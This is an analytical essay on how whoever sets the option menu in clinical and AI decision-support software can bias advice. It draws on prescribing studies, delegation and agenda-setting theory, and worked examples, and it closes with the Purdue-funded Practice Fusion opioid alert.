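# Who sets the option menu in AI decision support, and how it biases advice

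## What an option menu is and who shapes it

Software that advises people works from an option menu, which is the set of actions it can recommend or display, together with their wording, their order and any preselected choices. The menu setter is the person or body that decides what is on the menu and how it looks. Most research on how menus affect advice comes from medicine, because doctors now order a large share of treatments on a computer, and the records show what they ordered before and after someone changed the screen.

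Doctors in the intensive care unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in England, prescribed intravenous fluids from a series of menus, including a template of fluids for use as a bolus, a dose given quickly. In April 2009 the unit removed one fluid, a starch solution, from the template, though doctors could still prescribe it elsewhere in the same system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, reported that average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient. In a fuller analysis of 6,199 patients, Bourdeaux, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Using ‘nudge’ principles for order set design*, found that the share of patients who received any starch fell from 54.1% to 3.1%, and that the drop lasted. These are before-and-after comparisons, so changing medical opinion may explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it, because the unit's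 clinicians had already meant to use less starch and still gave it regularly until the template changed.

The template is a simple piece of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians alerts, suggestions or answers about a patient's care. CDS often sits inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read patient records and place orders. A common form of CDS is the order set, a prepared list of tests, drugs and other orders for one condition or situation. Some of these orders may be pre-selected. A pre-selected order is a default, the option or quantity that takes effect unless the user changes it. Researchers use the word "default" loosely. Herbert and colleagues call the starch a default, although they describe it as one of several fluids on a list.

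An AI system's action space is the full list of actions it can choose among. A model with four treatments in its action space will never recommend a fifth, even if it ranks those four perfectly. If testers score it on the same four, its accuracy score will not reflect the missing treatment, however much that treatment would have helped the patient. A chatbot that writes free text has no such fixed list, but its developer still narrows what it is likely to suggest through the training data, the instructions and the documents it draws on.

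### How a menu can tilt advice

Whoever sets the menu can bias advice by choosing which options to include or leave out, how finely to divide them, how to order and group them, which to pre-select, and which patients the menu appears for.

Adding one option to a menu can change what doctors prescribe. In August 2018 a hospital system changed the order set that its junior doctors used when admitting patients to intensive care. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set* (2020) compared 100 patients admitted before the change with 100 admitted after it. The old set offered one class of drug for preventing stress ulcers, proton-pump inhibitors, and the new set added a second, H2 blockers. The share of patients prescribed H2 blockers rose from 0 to 20%, while orders for proton-pump inhibitors fell from 45% to 25%. Nobody had trained the doctors on the new set, so the added option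 probably caused the change. The number of options can matter too. In the randomised trial *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, doctors shown several suitable alternatives were more likely to move away from the existing plan.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that an option is missing. The same intensive care order set left out Plasma-Lyte A, a balanced salt solution, because of its cost. Many doctors apparently ordered it anyway by going outside the set, but they had to know it existed to do so.

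Menus also differ in how finely they divide the options. Suppose a menu for coughs lists six antibiotics by name and groups all over-the-counter remedies under one entry. A menu that named each remedy and grouped the antibiotics would offer the same treatments, but would probably lead to different prescriptions. People tend to spread their choices across whatever groups they see, an effect called partition dependence. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes studies of the effect in charity donations, wine and food. However, splitting an option does not always lead people to choose it more. The 2018 order set also gained a second entry for acetaminophen (paracetamol), which offered regular doses as an alternative to doses as needed, but no doctor used it.

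The order of a list can cause harm that no one intended. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, described a hospital system that listed blood tests for the epilepsy drug phenytoin alphabetically. This put "free phenytoin", an expensive test that the hospital had to send to an outside lab, ahead of "total phenytoin", which was quicker and usually the right test.

A much larger example comes from English general practice. National safety guidance there tells doctors to prescribe the transplant drugs ciclosporin and tacrolimus, and higher doses of the heart drug diltiazem, by brand name, because different versions may not act alike in the body. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing* (MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) found that 12% of about 2.6 million such prescriptions in 2018 breached the guidance. The odds of a breach were about four times as high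 in practices using the EMIS record system as in those using its main rival, SystmOne. A pharmacist then tried both systems and found that EMIS put the generic version at the top of the list even when the user searched for a brand, while SystmOne returned nothing for the generic names unless the user ticked a separate box. EMIS did display a warning, but it appeared in a pop-up alongside other warnings and was easy to override. The list order is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference, because the pharmacist spent only one half-hour session on each system and practices can adapt their own settings. EMIS changed its software after the researchers shared a draft.

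People who set a menu can also misjudge how rearranging it will affect choices. When the American hospital moved lactated Ringer's solution to the top of its fluid list, above normal saline, orders for lactated Ringer's fell from 17% to 4%. The rearrangement may have contributed little to the drop, because the later patients needed less fluid and many may have arrived from the emergency department already on saline.

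Pre-selection seems the strongest of these tools because it works on people who do nothing. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes the opposite approach, active choice, in which the software asks for a decision and ticks nothing in advance. In one study that *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set* cites, a hospital pre-selected a blood test after transfusions and testing rose fivefold, then fell by as much when the hospital undid the change. Bundling carries a related risk, because a doctor can place an unintended order along with the intended ones. In *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, a doctor describes prescribing an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a type of drug that can set off asthma attacks, to a patient with asthma because it was "hidden" in an order set for use after surgery.

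All this assumes that the menu appears. *Increasing Screening Rates for Comorbidities in Adolescents with Elevated Body Mass Index* describes a children's clinic system in which a pop-up first suggests adding a weight diagnosis to the patient's problem list. The software then suggests an obesity order set for patients with that diagnosis on their list. If the doctor dismisses the pop-up, the order set may never appear, so whoever writes such a rule is choosing which patients get the menu as well as which treatments are on it.

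### Who can act as menu setter

| Menu setter | What it can control | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Search results, list order, alerts, factory settings | Sales and renewals; advertising income if the software is free |
| Hospital committee | Order sets, local defaults, products in stock | More consistent care; lower spending |
| Insurer or pharmacy benefit manager | "Preferred" labels, cost prompts | Lower drug costs; rebates from manufacturers |
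| Drug or device maker | Alerts and wording it pays for | Sales |
| Guideline panel | The recommendations that others turn into menus | Professional standing; income, where members have industry ties |
| Government | Safety rules, software regulation, public coverage | Safer care; lower public spending |
| AI developer | Action space, training data, source documents, instructions | Revenue; less legal exposure; cheaper development |

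Only some of these interests are close to the patient's. In late 2004 an insurer, Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield of New Jersey, began offering subsidised prescribing software to doctors who wrote many prescriptions. Caremark, a pharmacy benefit manager (a company that runs drug coverage for insurers), activated the software. From September 2005 a doctor who picked certain blood-pressure drugs saw the message "Consider preferred brands Avapro, Diovan". Pevnick, Li and colleagues (2014) studied these drugs together with inhaled steroids in *Effect of electronic prescribing with formulary decision support*. Among the 74 doctors who used the software most, the share of prescriptions for preferred brands rose from 61% to 78% once the messages began. The software had shown symbols beside the drug names from the start, but these had made no detectable difference. Patients saved very little, since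 a typical monthly payment for the blood-pressure drugs was $10.60 for a preferred brand and $11.81 for another.

Hospitals also have budgets to manage. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Two Nudges in a Hospital's Electronic Prescribing System* (2022), Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues worked with a hospital's lead pharmacist to show prescribers the percentage cost difference between two brands of the bowel drug mesalazine.

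Governments shape menus less directly. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on conditions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one selected answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the revision "a bit confusing" because the text still excludes software that gives a specific treatment output or directive. In practice, developers now have more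 room to offer a single option, and they will often be the first to judge whether any other is clinically appropriate.

Several parties usually shape an option menu, at different levels. For the 2018 intensive care order set, national guidelines provided the rationale for regular acetaminophen, a hospital committee approved the changes, and cost kept Plasma-Lyte A out of the set. The emergency department's own order sets, most of which had saline as the main fluid, had already shaped treatment before the patient reached the unit.

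### Conflicts of interest, and menus that nobody meant to tilt

A conflict of interest is a second interest, often financial, that could improperly influence a judgment made on someone else's behalf. The term describes the position of the person setting the menu, who may still choose well. For example, a hospital pharmacist who promotes the cheaper of two equivalent brands has a budget to protect, but the savings may pay for another patient's care.

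Menus can also be biased deliberately. A drug maker may pay for an alert that promotes its product, as Purdue Pharma paid the EHR company Practice Fusion for alerts about opioids. But Zimmerman, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argues that such software would favour drugs even if nobody paid. Its designers work from medical data, in which people who got better without a prescription barely appear, and they may find a drug easier to build in than a diet. A learning system may then recommend a drug more often because doctors already prescribe it more often. Zimmerman does not measure this effect, but the mechanism is plausible, and the phenytoin list shows that a menu can be biased without anyone intending it.

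Fear of liability can also narrow a menu. A developer or hospital may leave out a reasonable but unusual treatment because it expects listing the treatment to cause more legal trouble than omitting it. Users also have reason to be cautious. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a clinician may face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

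The patient gets the same treatment whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. A ban on payments would have done nothing about alphabetical order.

### Automation bias

Automation bias makes it harder for even a trained user to notice a poor menu and look beyond it. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) defines this bias as the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and overlook information that contradicts them. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. People may be no better at resisting wrong advice from other people.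 In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice did similar harm when doctors believed it came from a human expert.

Those doctors at least had a wrong answer to question. A tilted menu may produce advice that is correct among the listed options, which gives the user less to catch. The closest evidence on omissions is a small study of ten breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for treating a system's silence as reassurance. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly, and a missing treatment differs somewhat from a missing alarm, but users are probably not much better at noticing a missing treatment.

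### Why there has to be a menu

Removing the menu is not a real alternative. A doctor admitting a patient at night has dozens of orders to place, and a good order set makes forgetting one less likely. At one large academic hospital, introducing an order set for septic shock coincided with better treatment and fewer deaths within 28 days. A search box still has to put some result first, as EMIS users found. Active choice removes the default, but someone still has to write the list of options.

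The practical questions are who sets the menu and whether anyone else can check it. The Bristol unit changed its own template, counted what happened and published the figures. Most general practices in England run add-on software that produces further prompts. MacKenna and colleagues tried to study the effect of those prompts but could not, because there was no national record of which ones ran where and private requests for the data failed.

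## Working out what a restricted menu costs the person advised

A restricted menu costs the person advised the value of the best feasible option minus the value of the best option on the list. Let A be the set of feasible options, M the menu, and u(a) the value of option a to the patient. The loss from the menu is then

$$\max_{a \in A} u(a) \; - \; \max_{a \in M} u(a)$$

The loss is zero whenever the menu contains the best option, even if that is the only option. The loss is never negative, because every option on the menu is also feasible. *Matching with Choice* (2025), a paper on offering patients a choice of healthcare provider, uses a similar formula and calls the result "menu loss".

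The main difficulty is choosing A and u. A vendor that counts only the products it supports as feasible will find no loss. A better rule is to count any treatment that a competent doctor could have ordered for this patient without the software. Someone also has to decide whether u includes cost. The American hospital that left Plasma-Lyte A out of its order set to save money imposed a loss on any patient who would have done better with it, but the result might be different if the calculation included what the hospital did with the savings.

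### A worked example

Suppose a patient has four possible treatments but is allergic to one of them, penicillin. The menu setter earns a different margin on each treatment.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Setter's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Generic pill | 10 | 1 |
| Branded pill | 9 | 5 |
| Infusion | 6 | 8 |
| Penicillin | −50 | 0 |

A perfect ranker is software that always finds the listed option with the highest value to the patient. Given the full menu, it recommends the generic pill. If the setter deletes the generic pill, the ranker recommends the branded one, so the patient loses 1 and the setter gains 4. If the setter deletes both pills, the ranker recommends the infusion, so the patient loses 4 and the setter gains 7 compared with the full menu.

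The ranker always picks the best listed option, so its accuracy within the menu is 100% in all three cases and cannot reveal the bias. Retraining the ranker would not remove the bias.

People are also unlikely to notice that the generic pill is missing, because the branded pill is nearly as good and a loss of 1 would be hard to detect in any single patient. A setter looking for profit will do best by deleting options that are slightly better for patients but much less profitable than the next-best option for them.

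The formula needs two adjustments to bring it closer to practice. First, doctors can often order something that is not on the menu, as they did for the 3.1% of Bristol patients who still received starch after it was removed from the template. If one doctor in four orders the generic pill anyway, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.75. Second, a menu serves many patients, so the loss has to be averaged over them, which can hide a serious harm to a few. Leaving out a treatment that is 20 points better for one patient in 200 gives an average loss of 0.1 points, the same as leaving out a treatment that is 1 point better for one patient in ten.

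### When a shorter menu helps

Real systems make mistakes, so a setter can have a defensible reason to remove options. Suppose the ranker picks the best listed option 95% of the time and the worst 5% of the time. With all four treatments on the menu, the patient's expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7.0. Removing penicillin leaves the infusion as the worst option and raises the expected value to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8. Removing the generic pill as well lowers it to 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 6 = 8.85.

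| Menu | Patient's expected value | Loss from the menu | Loss from ranking errors | Setter's expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four treatments | 7.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Without penicillin | 9.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| Without penicillin or the generic pill | 8.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 5.15 |
| Infusion only | 6.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

The two losses add up to the patient's shortfall from 10. *Matching with Choice* splits losses in much the same way. Offering every patient every provider removes the menu loss but can waste value because patients choose one after another.

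A test on the listed options can detect only the loss from ranking errors. Once penicillin is off the menu, that loss keeps shrinking as the menu gets worse for the patient. A tester who relied on this test would rate the infusion-only menu best, because a ranker with only one option cannot make a ranking error.

### Why the comparison decides the verdict

For the patient, a menu that leaves out both penicillin and the generic pill is 1.85 better than an unrestricted menu and 0.95 worse than one that leaves out only penicillin. Both figures are correct, but a vendor defending the menu will quote the 1.85 and a critic will quote the 0.95.

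The critic's comparison is better because penicillin could be removed without also removing the generic pill. Removing penicillin adds 2.8 and removing the generic pill subtracts 0.95, in either order. The vendor's figure combines the two effects, so the gain from the safety measure hides the loss from the profitable omission. Asking for a separate justification of each omission would address this.

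A buyer might also compare the system with what doctors achieve unaided. If that were worth 8, the self-serving menu would still be an improvement. This is a fair reason to buy the system if nothing better is on sale, but it does not justify leaving out the generic pill.

The vendor's comparison also depends on the ranker's error rate, e. The full menu is worth 10 − 60e to the patient and the self-serving menu 9 − 3e, so the self-serving menu is better once e passes about 1.75%. Above 6.7%, even the infusion alone is better than the full menu. An honest menu that drops only penicillin is worth 10 − 4e, which is 1 − e more than the self-serving one. As rankers improve, the safety case for restriction therefore gets weaker, and the patient loses slightly more from the self-serving deletion. A vendor that justified its omissions by an older model's errors should have to justify them again for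 the new one.

The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. If the ranker mistakenly picked the second-best option instead of the worst, the full menu would be worth 9.95 and there would be almost no reason to shorten it.

With the original numbers, the best menu would list only the generic pill, but only because the example has a single patient. Setters write menus before patients arrive, and the next patient may need the infusion. A short menu that prevents some bad choices therefore also rules out some good ones.

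### Delegation theory

Economists study this trade-off as the problem of delegation. A principal, who has the right to decide, relies on an agent, who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot use payments to correct the agent's incentives, and so limits the options and lets the agent choose among them. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the theory to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1978 thesis and his later paper *On The Theory of Delegation*. A survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), reduces the problem to choosing the set of permitted decisions, D, that maximises

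$$\mathbb{E}\left[ u_P\big(d_D(\theta), \theta\big) \right]$$

Here θ is the state of the case, which only the agent sees, and d_D(θ) is the decision the agent picks from D, the one that is best by the agent's own measure. The principal foresees this and wants the D that gives the best average result (the E in the formula) by the principal's measure, u_P, over all the cases that may arise.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009) describe Holmström's standard case in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent wants a decision higher than that by a fixed amount, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its own ideal. The principal does best by capping the agent's decision. As the agent's bias grows, the permitted range shrinks, until the principal allows only one decision.

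The same reasoning applies to drug doses. Suppose patients need between 0 and 10 units of a drug, and a doctor who is paid per unit wants to give each patient 2 units too many. A health service that cannot examine the patients does best to cap the dose at 8. A patient who needs 3 units still gets 5, but a patient who needs 9 gets 8 instead of 11. The cap reduces the average squared error from 4 to about 2.9. Giving everyone 5 units would raise it to about 8.3, so letting the biased doctor choose, even without a cap, is better than ignoring what the doctor knows.

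The best restriction is sometimes a gap in the menu rather than a cap. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In other cases the principal may do better by removing options from the middle. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a judge who forbids jurors to compromise on a lesser charge. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, studied a principal who has no idea how common each kind of case is and wants to limit the worst outcome. Their best rule keeps one default option, removes everything just above it, and allows a higher range whose limits the principal sets partly at random. The gap stops the agent from choosing an option slightly above the default in cases that do not call for it. A missing middle option is therefore not proof of self-dealing,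 and an auditor has to check who gains from the gap.

Treatments usually come as a list of separate options, a case that Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) examine in *Simple Delegated Choice*. In one of their examples, a health service relies on a doctor who earns a share of each treatment's cost. They propose removing every treatment on which the doctor's bias exceeds a threshold, which here amounts to a price cap. If the treatments' values are statistically independent, the best threshold gives the health service at least a third of the value it would get from the best possible menu. That guarantee is weak, and it fails if the doctor also has an outside option of uncertain value that the service cannot forbid.

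For the four treatments above, this rule removes the infusion first and then the branded pill, because they have the largest margins. A self-serving setter removes the generic pill first, because it has the smallest.

### When the biased party sets the limits

In delegation theory, the principal limits the options of a biased agent. In AI decision support, the bias may instead lie with whoever sets the limits. A vendor with something to sell may write the list of options, and a doctor or model trying to do the best for the patient then chooses from it.

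Suppose the roles in the dose example are reversed, so that the software picks the listed dose closest to what the patient needs, while the vendor that writes the list would like every patient to get 2 units more. By the same arithmetic, the vendor sets a floor instead of a cap and removes every dose below 4. A patient who needs 1 unit gets 4, while a patient who needs 6 still gets 6. The vendor's average squared error, measured from the doses it would like to sell, falls from 4 to about 2.9, the same improvement the health service got from its cap. The patients' average squared error, measured from the doses they need, rises from 0 to about 2.1. Restricting the list benefits whoever writes it, and helps patients only to the extent that the writer's goals match theirs.

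Often more than one party restricts the menu. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for when an organisation hands judgement to an AI model whose limits the vendor has already set. A hospital in this position can write its own instructions and workflows, but these can only change the model's behaviour within the vendor's limits.

The hospital may not know which way those limits are biased either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that the classic models are unrealistic for AI systems because they assume the principal knows the agent's bias. This is a fair criticism of Holmström's cap, which depends on the exact size of the bias. It has less force against the rule proposed by He and colleagues, who prove that it remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias. A buyer who knows how a vendor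 makes money can at least guess the direction of the bias, but estimating its size is much harder.

### Accept or override

A menu can shrink to one recommendation, which the user accepts or overrides. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is the classic analysis of such a choice. In it, an official called the agenda setter proposes a budget to voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The agenda setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

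Suppose an approver's ideal is 5, and they dislike an outcome above it as much as one equally far below it. If the fallback is 2, the approver will accept anything from 2 to 8, so a proposer who wants the highest number possible proposes 8. If the fallback is 4, the approver accepts only 4 to 6, and the proposer gets 6. As long as the fallback is below the ideal, the proposer gets twice the ideal minus the fallback, and the approver ends up no better off than if there had been no proposal.

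Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge either way. They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, in which every programme's budget starts again from zero, might increase spending, because legislators who cannot let a service close will accept a high budget for it.

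A proposer with limited ambitions, whose own ideal is 7, would propose 7 when the fallback is 2 but would get only 6 when the fallback is 4. A good fallback protects the approver from this proposer as well as from a more ambitious one.

A doctor's fallback is whatever happens after an override. It is good for a specialist who knows the alternatives and can order one in two clicks, but poor for a tired junior doctor who must search for another drug, work out the dose and type a reason for refusing. Suppose the ideal is at 5 and the doctor's own plan is at 4. If the trouble of overriding is as bad as being one more unit away from the ideal, the doctor will accept anything up to 7 instead of 6.

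This makes the software case worse than the political one in one respect, because a software vendor may design the override screen as well as the recommendation, whereas the official in the budget model cannot change the fallback. Easy overrides therefore protect even the doctors who rarely use them, because they limit how far the vendor can push its recommendation. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether the advice is good, since the approver accepts 8 in one case and 6 in the other.

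The proposer in this model knows what the approver will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) drops this assumption and lets the proposer offer a whole menu. If a veto is enough of a threat, the proposer does best to offer everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, and the approver often gets exactly what she wants. Under other conditions, the proposer offers only that ideal. So a vendor that is unsure what its users will accept and worried about overrides may offer a broad menu out of self-interest. Automation bias weakens this incentive, because a vendor has less reason to fear overrides from doctors who rarely make them.

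Committees may be in a weaker position than individual doctors. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to what the legislature last passed. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many policy settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This result does not apply to a doctor deciding alone, who can refuse every change for the worse, but it might apply to a hospital committee that approves an order set in stages, if its members want different things and the same person drafts every version.

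### What an adviser's choices reveal

If an AI adviser keeps recommending profitable treatments, one way to work out its preferences is to vary the menu and see what it picks. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, prove how far this can work when the adviser may misread the menu. In their model, the adviser first interprets the menu, possibly leaving out listed options or adding unlisted ones, and then picks whichever option in its interpretation ranks highest in a fixed order of preference. An observer sees the menu and the pick, but not the interpretation.

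Kops and Tsakas begin with a weak assumption called monotonicity: if the adviser considers an option on a short menu, it also considers that option on any longer menu that contains the short one. Suppose the adviser picks diet from a short menu and a drug from a longer menu that contains the short one. It must have considered diet both times, so it prefers the drug to diet. An observer can combine such findings. If the adviser also prefers diet to surgery, it prefers the drug to surgery. Kops and Tsakas prove that, under monotonicity alone, the observer can learn nothing about the adviser's preferences beyond these direct comparisons and those that follow from combining them.

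An adviser that picks the drug from a menu of drug and diet may prefer the drug, or it may have overlooked diet. Offering diet alone can show which is true. If the adviser then recommends diet, it does consider diet, and so it prefers the drug. If it recommends the drug even when only diet is listed, the observer still cannot tell. So an adviser's recommendations could match a patient's preferences every time even though its own preferences differ.

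A stronger assumption, double monotonicity, solves the identification problem. It allows the adviser to mistake one option for another, but only consistently, as if someone had swapped the labels. The observer can then recover both the full order of preference and the swapped labels. The advice may still be useless, because such an adviser can recommend options not on the menu. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser picks y when offered only x.

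The weak axiom of revealed preference, a test from economics, requires that an adviser that picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. If the adviser's picks from every possible menu pass this test, the observer can treat the adviser as reading each menu correctly and can recover the adviser's full order of preference.

The most discouraging result is that an adviser's choices reveal nothing about its preferences if it always picks something from the menu but may ignore other options without any consistent pattern. An observer can explain any pick by supposing that the adviser ignored everything else. A language model could easily behave this way, considering diet in a list of three treatments but overlooking it in a list of forty. A hospital that checks only whether each recommendation comes from the approved list therefore learns nothing about what the system favours.

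The model also assumes that an adviser always gives the same answer to the same menu, but language models often do not. Kops and Tsakas leave random choice to later work. The method depends on an observer who can put options back on the menu, and she can restore only those she knows about. If the setter deleted the generic pill before she arrived, she needs a list of feasible treatments from somebody else.

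## Tracing who wrote the menu: the Practice Fusion pain alert

Even a full list of feasible treatments cannot show why an option is on the menu. Finding out takes contracts, drafts and emails, which companies rarely publish. One exception is the pain alert that Purdue Pharma paid for, which ran from 2016 to 2019 in the software of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company. Purdue's marketing staff helped to design the alert, as Practice Fusion admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which prosecutors filed with a federal court in Vermont. The formal charges, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), contain more detail, but the company admitted only the parts that the *Statement of Facts* repeats.

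### A free record system and the companies that paid for it

Practice Fusion generally gave its EHR to doctors free, and tens of thousands of clinicians used it in millions of patient visits each month. Part of the company's income came from drug makers, which paid it to create alerts that appeared while a clinician was seeing a patient and suggested something to consider, a test to do or a form to complete. Free AI tools that carry advertising are funded in a similar way.

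In autumn 2013 the company began talks with Purdue, which sold OxyContin and other extended-release opioids, strong painkillers that release the drug slowly. The court papers call Purdue "Pharma Co. X". The two companies first discussed an alert to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including whether the patient had a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee received an internal warning that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not.

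By March 2015 doctors had become warier of opioids, and the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling. That month Practice Fusion offered its software as a remedy, proposing an alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. Those objectives included targeting patients who had never taken an opioid and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue.

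Practice Fusion's staff then modelled what the alert would be worth to Purdue. In an April version, they predicted 2,777 extra patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,100 per patient. Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue would get back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent.

None of this went into the written proposal. The employee in charge of the account wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," and added, "We'll walk the client through the ROI." A colleague said the goal was to "sell it as a study" while getting commercial money to fund it. In September 2015 Practice Fusion presented the plan to marketing staff for all three of Purdue's brands. An internal email the next day reported that the marketers had no interest in a study and that for them "this was all about marketing". The study stayed in the proposal,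 partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

According to the *Information*, Purdue made its own forecasts, first of a 2 to 1 return and later of 1.31 to 1. The forecasts are good evidence of what both companies wanted from the alert, though they differ too much to be a reliable guide to what it would achieve.

### How extended-release opioids got onto the list

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Purdue's director of eMarketing and Practice Fusion's account manager then proposed edits meant to increase prescriptions. On 29 January 2016 the eMarketing director asked for a checkbox to record "Extended Release Opioid initiated", hoping it would prompt the doctor to reconsider the patient's treatment. On 3 February the account manager sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change.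 None of the three had experience treating pain with these drugs.

The contract took effect on 1 March. The marketers had made their most important edit about a month earlier, before there was a contract to review. Purdue agreed to pay $144,600 for a "Retrospective Analysis" and $815,100 for work on the alert, a total of $959,700.

Two weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Staff working on the alert at both companies read it and had almost four months to use it before the launch. Instead, in April, Purdue asked for a list of treatments from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with opioids added. The *Information* quotes an email from 14 April in which two Purdue doctors and the eMarketing director discussed using the article's options "plus opioids?".

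Physicians at both companies took part, so a reviewer who asked only whether a doctor had approved the menu would have been told yes. In May, a Practice Fusion employee complained that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the programme's main purpose.

### What the doctor saw

The alert went live on about 6 July 2016 and had three parts.

1. The first prompt encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
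2. The second suggested a questionnaire, the Brief Pain Inventory, for patients with a diagnosis of chronic pain or at least two scores of 4 or more in the previous three months. It asked about the patient's pain now, on average, and at its worst and least over the past day.
3. The third called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire.

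The clinician filled in the plan from a drop-down menu that listed nine courses of action in alphabetical order: additional drugs such as creams and antispasmodics, biofeedback, education, nerve stimulation and similar procedures, non-opioid painkillers, non-drug treatment such as physical therapy, opioids, referral to a pain specialist, and surgery. A tenth entry recorded that the pain had resolved.

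The rules controlled when the menu appeared but did not tailor its options to the patient. The menu included opioids for every patient who met the conditions, even if their pain was not severe, they had not tried other treatments, or they had never taken an opioid. A patient who reported a pain score of 4 for a sprained ankle in May and 4 for a burned hand in July would qualify.

The CDC guideline, as quoted in the *Statement of Facts*, recommended non-drug and non-opioid treatment over opioids for chronic pain. Doctors who started an opioid were to begin with an immediate-release one. They were to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The menu listed all the treatments as equal options. It also combined both kinds of opioid in one entry, "Opioid Therapy", followed by "short-acting"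 and "long-acting/extended release" in brackets, with no indication that the immediate-release kind should come first.

The journal article was also a poor basis for the list. It carried a warning that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain, and it named extended-release formulations among the risk factors for overdose and addiction. The alert included none of the precautions the article recommended, such as questionnaires to identify patients at risk of misuse, checks of prescription databases and urine tests.

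By the formula in the previous section, the loss from this menu was probably small, since a doctor who wanted physical therapy or a non-opioid painkiller could find it on the list. The problem was an added option that was wrong for many of the patients who triggered the menu, as penicillin was for the allergic patient in the worked example. The companies mainly left out safety checks, which a comparison of treatments alone would miss.

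The timing also mattered, because by the time the menu appeared, the software had directed the doctor's attention to the patient's pain, often through a detailed questionnaire. According to the *Information*, Purdue's marketing team had chosen that questionnaire, and a Purdue physician had listed as a concern that it "can increase ERO use" (ERO means extended-release opioid). The menu was in alphabetical order, which put opioids seventh, so a reviewer who looked for a favoured product at the top would have found nothing wrong.

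### Did it change prescribing?

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared in 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. It had appeared about 230 million times by the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. Clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The *Information* infers tens of thousands of additional prescriptions from that difference.

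The comparison alone cannot support that number. The second and third prompts appeared only for patients with pain, so the clinicians who saw them probably had more such patients and would have prescribed more opioids even without the alert. The contract also required Practice Fusion to promote the alert to clinicians who already prescribed anti-inflammatory painkillers or immediate-release opioids. Those clinicians may have been more likely than others to prescribe an extended-release opioid anyway.

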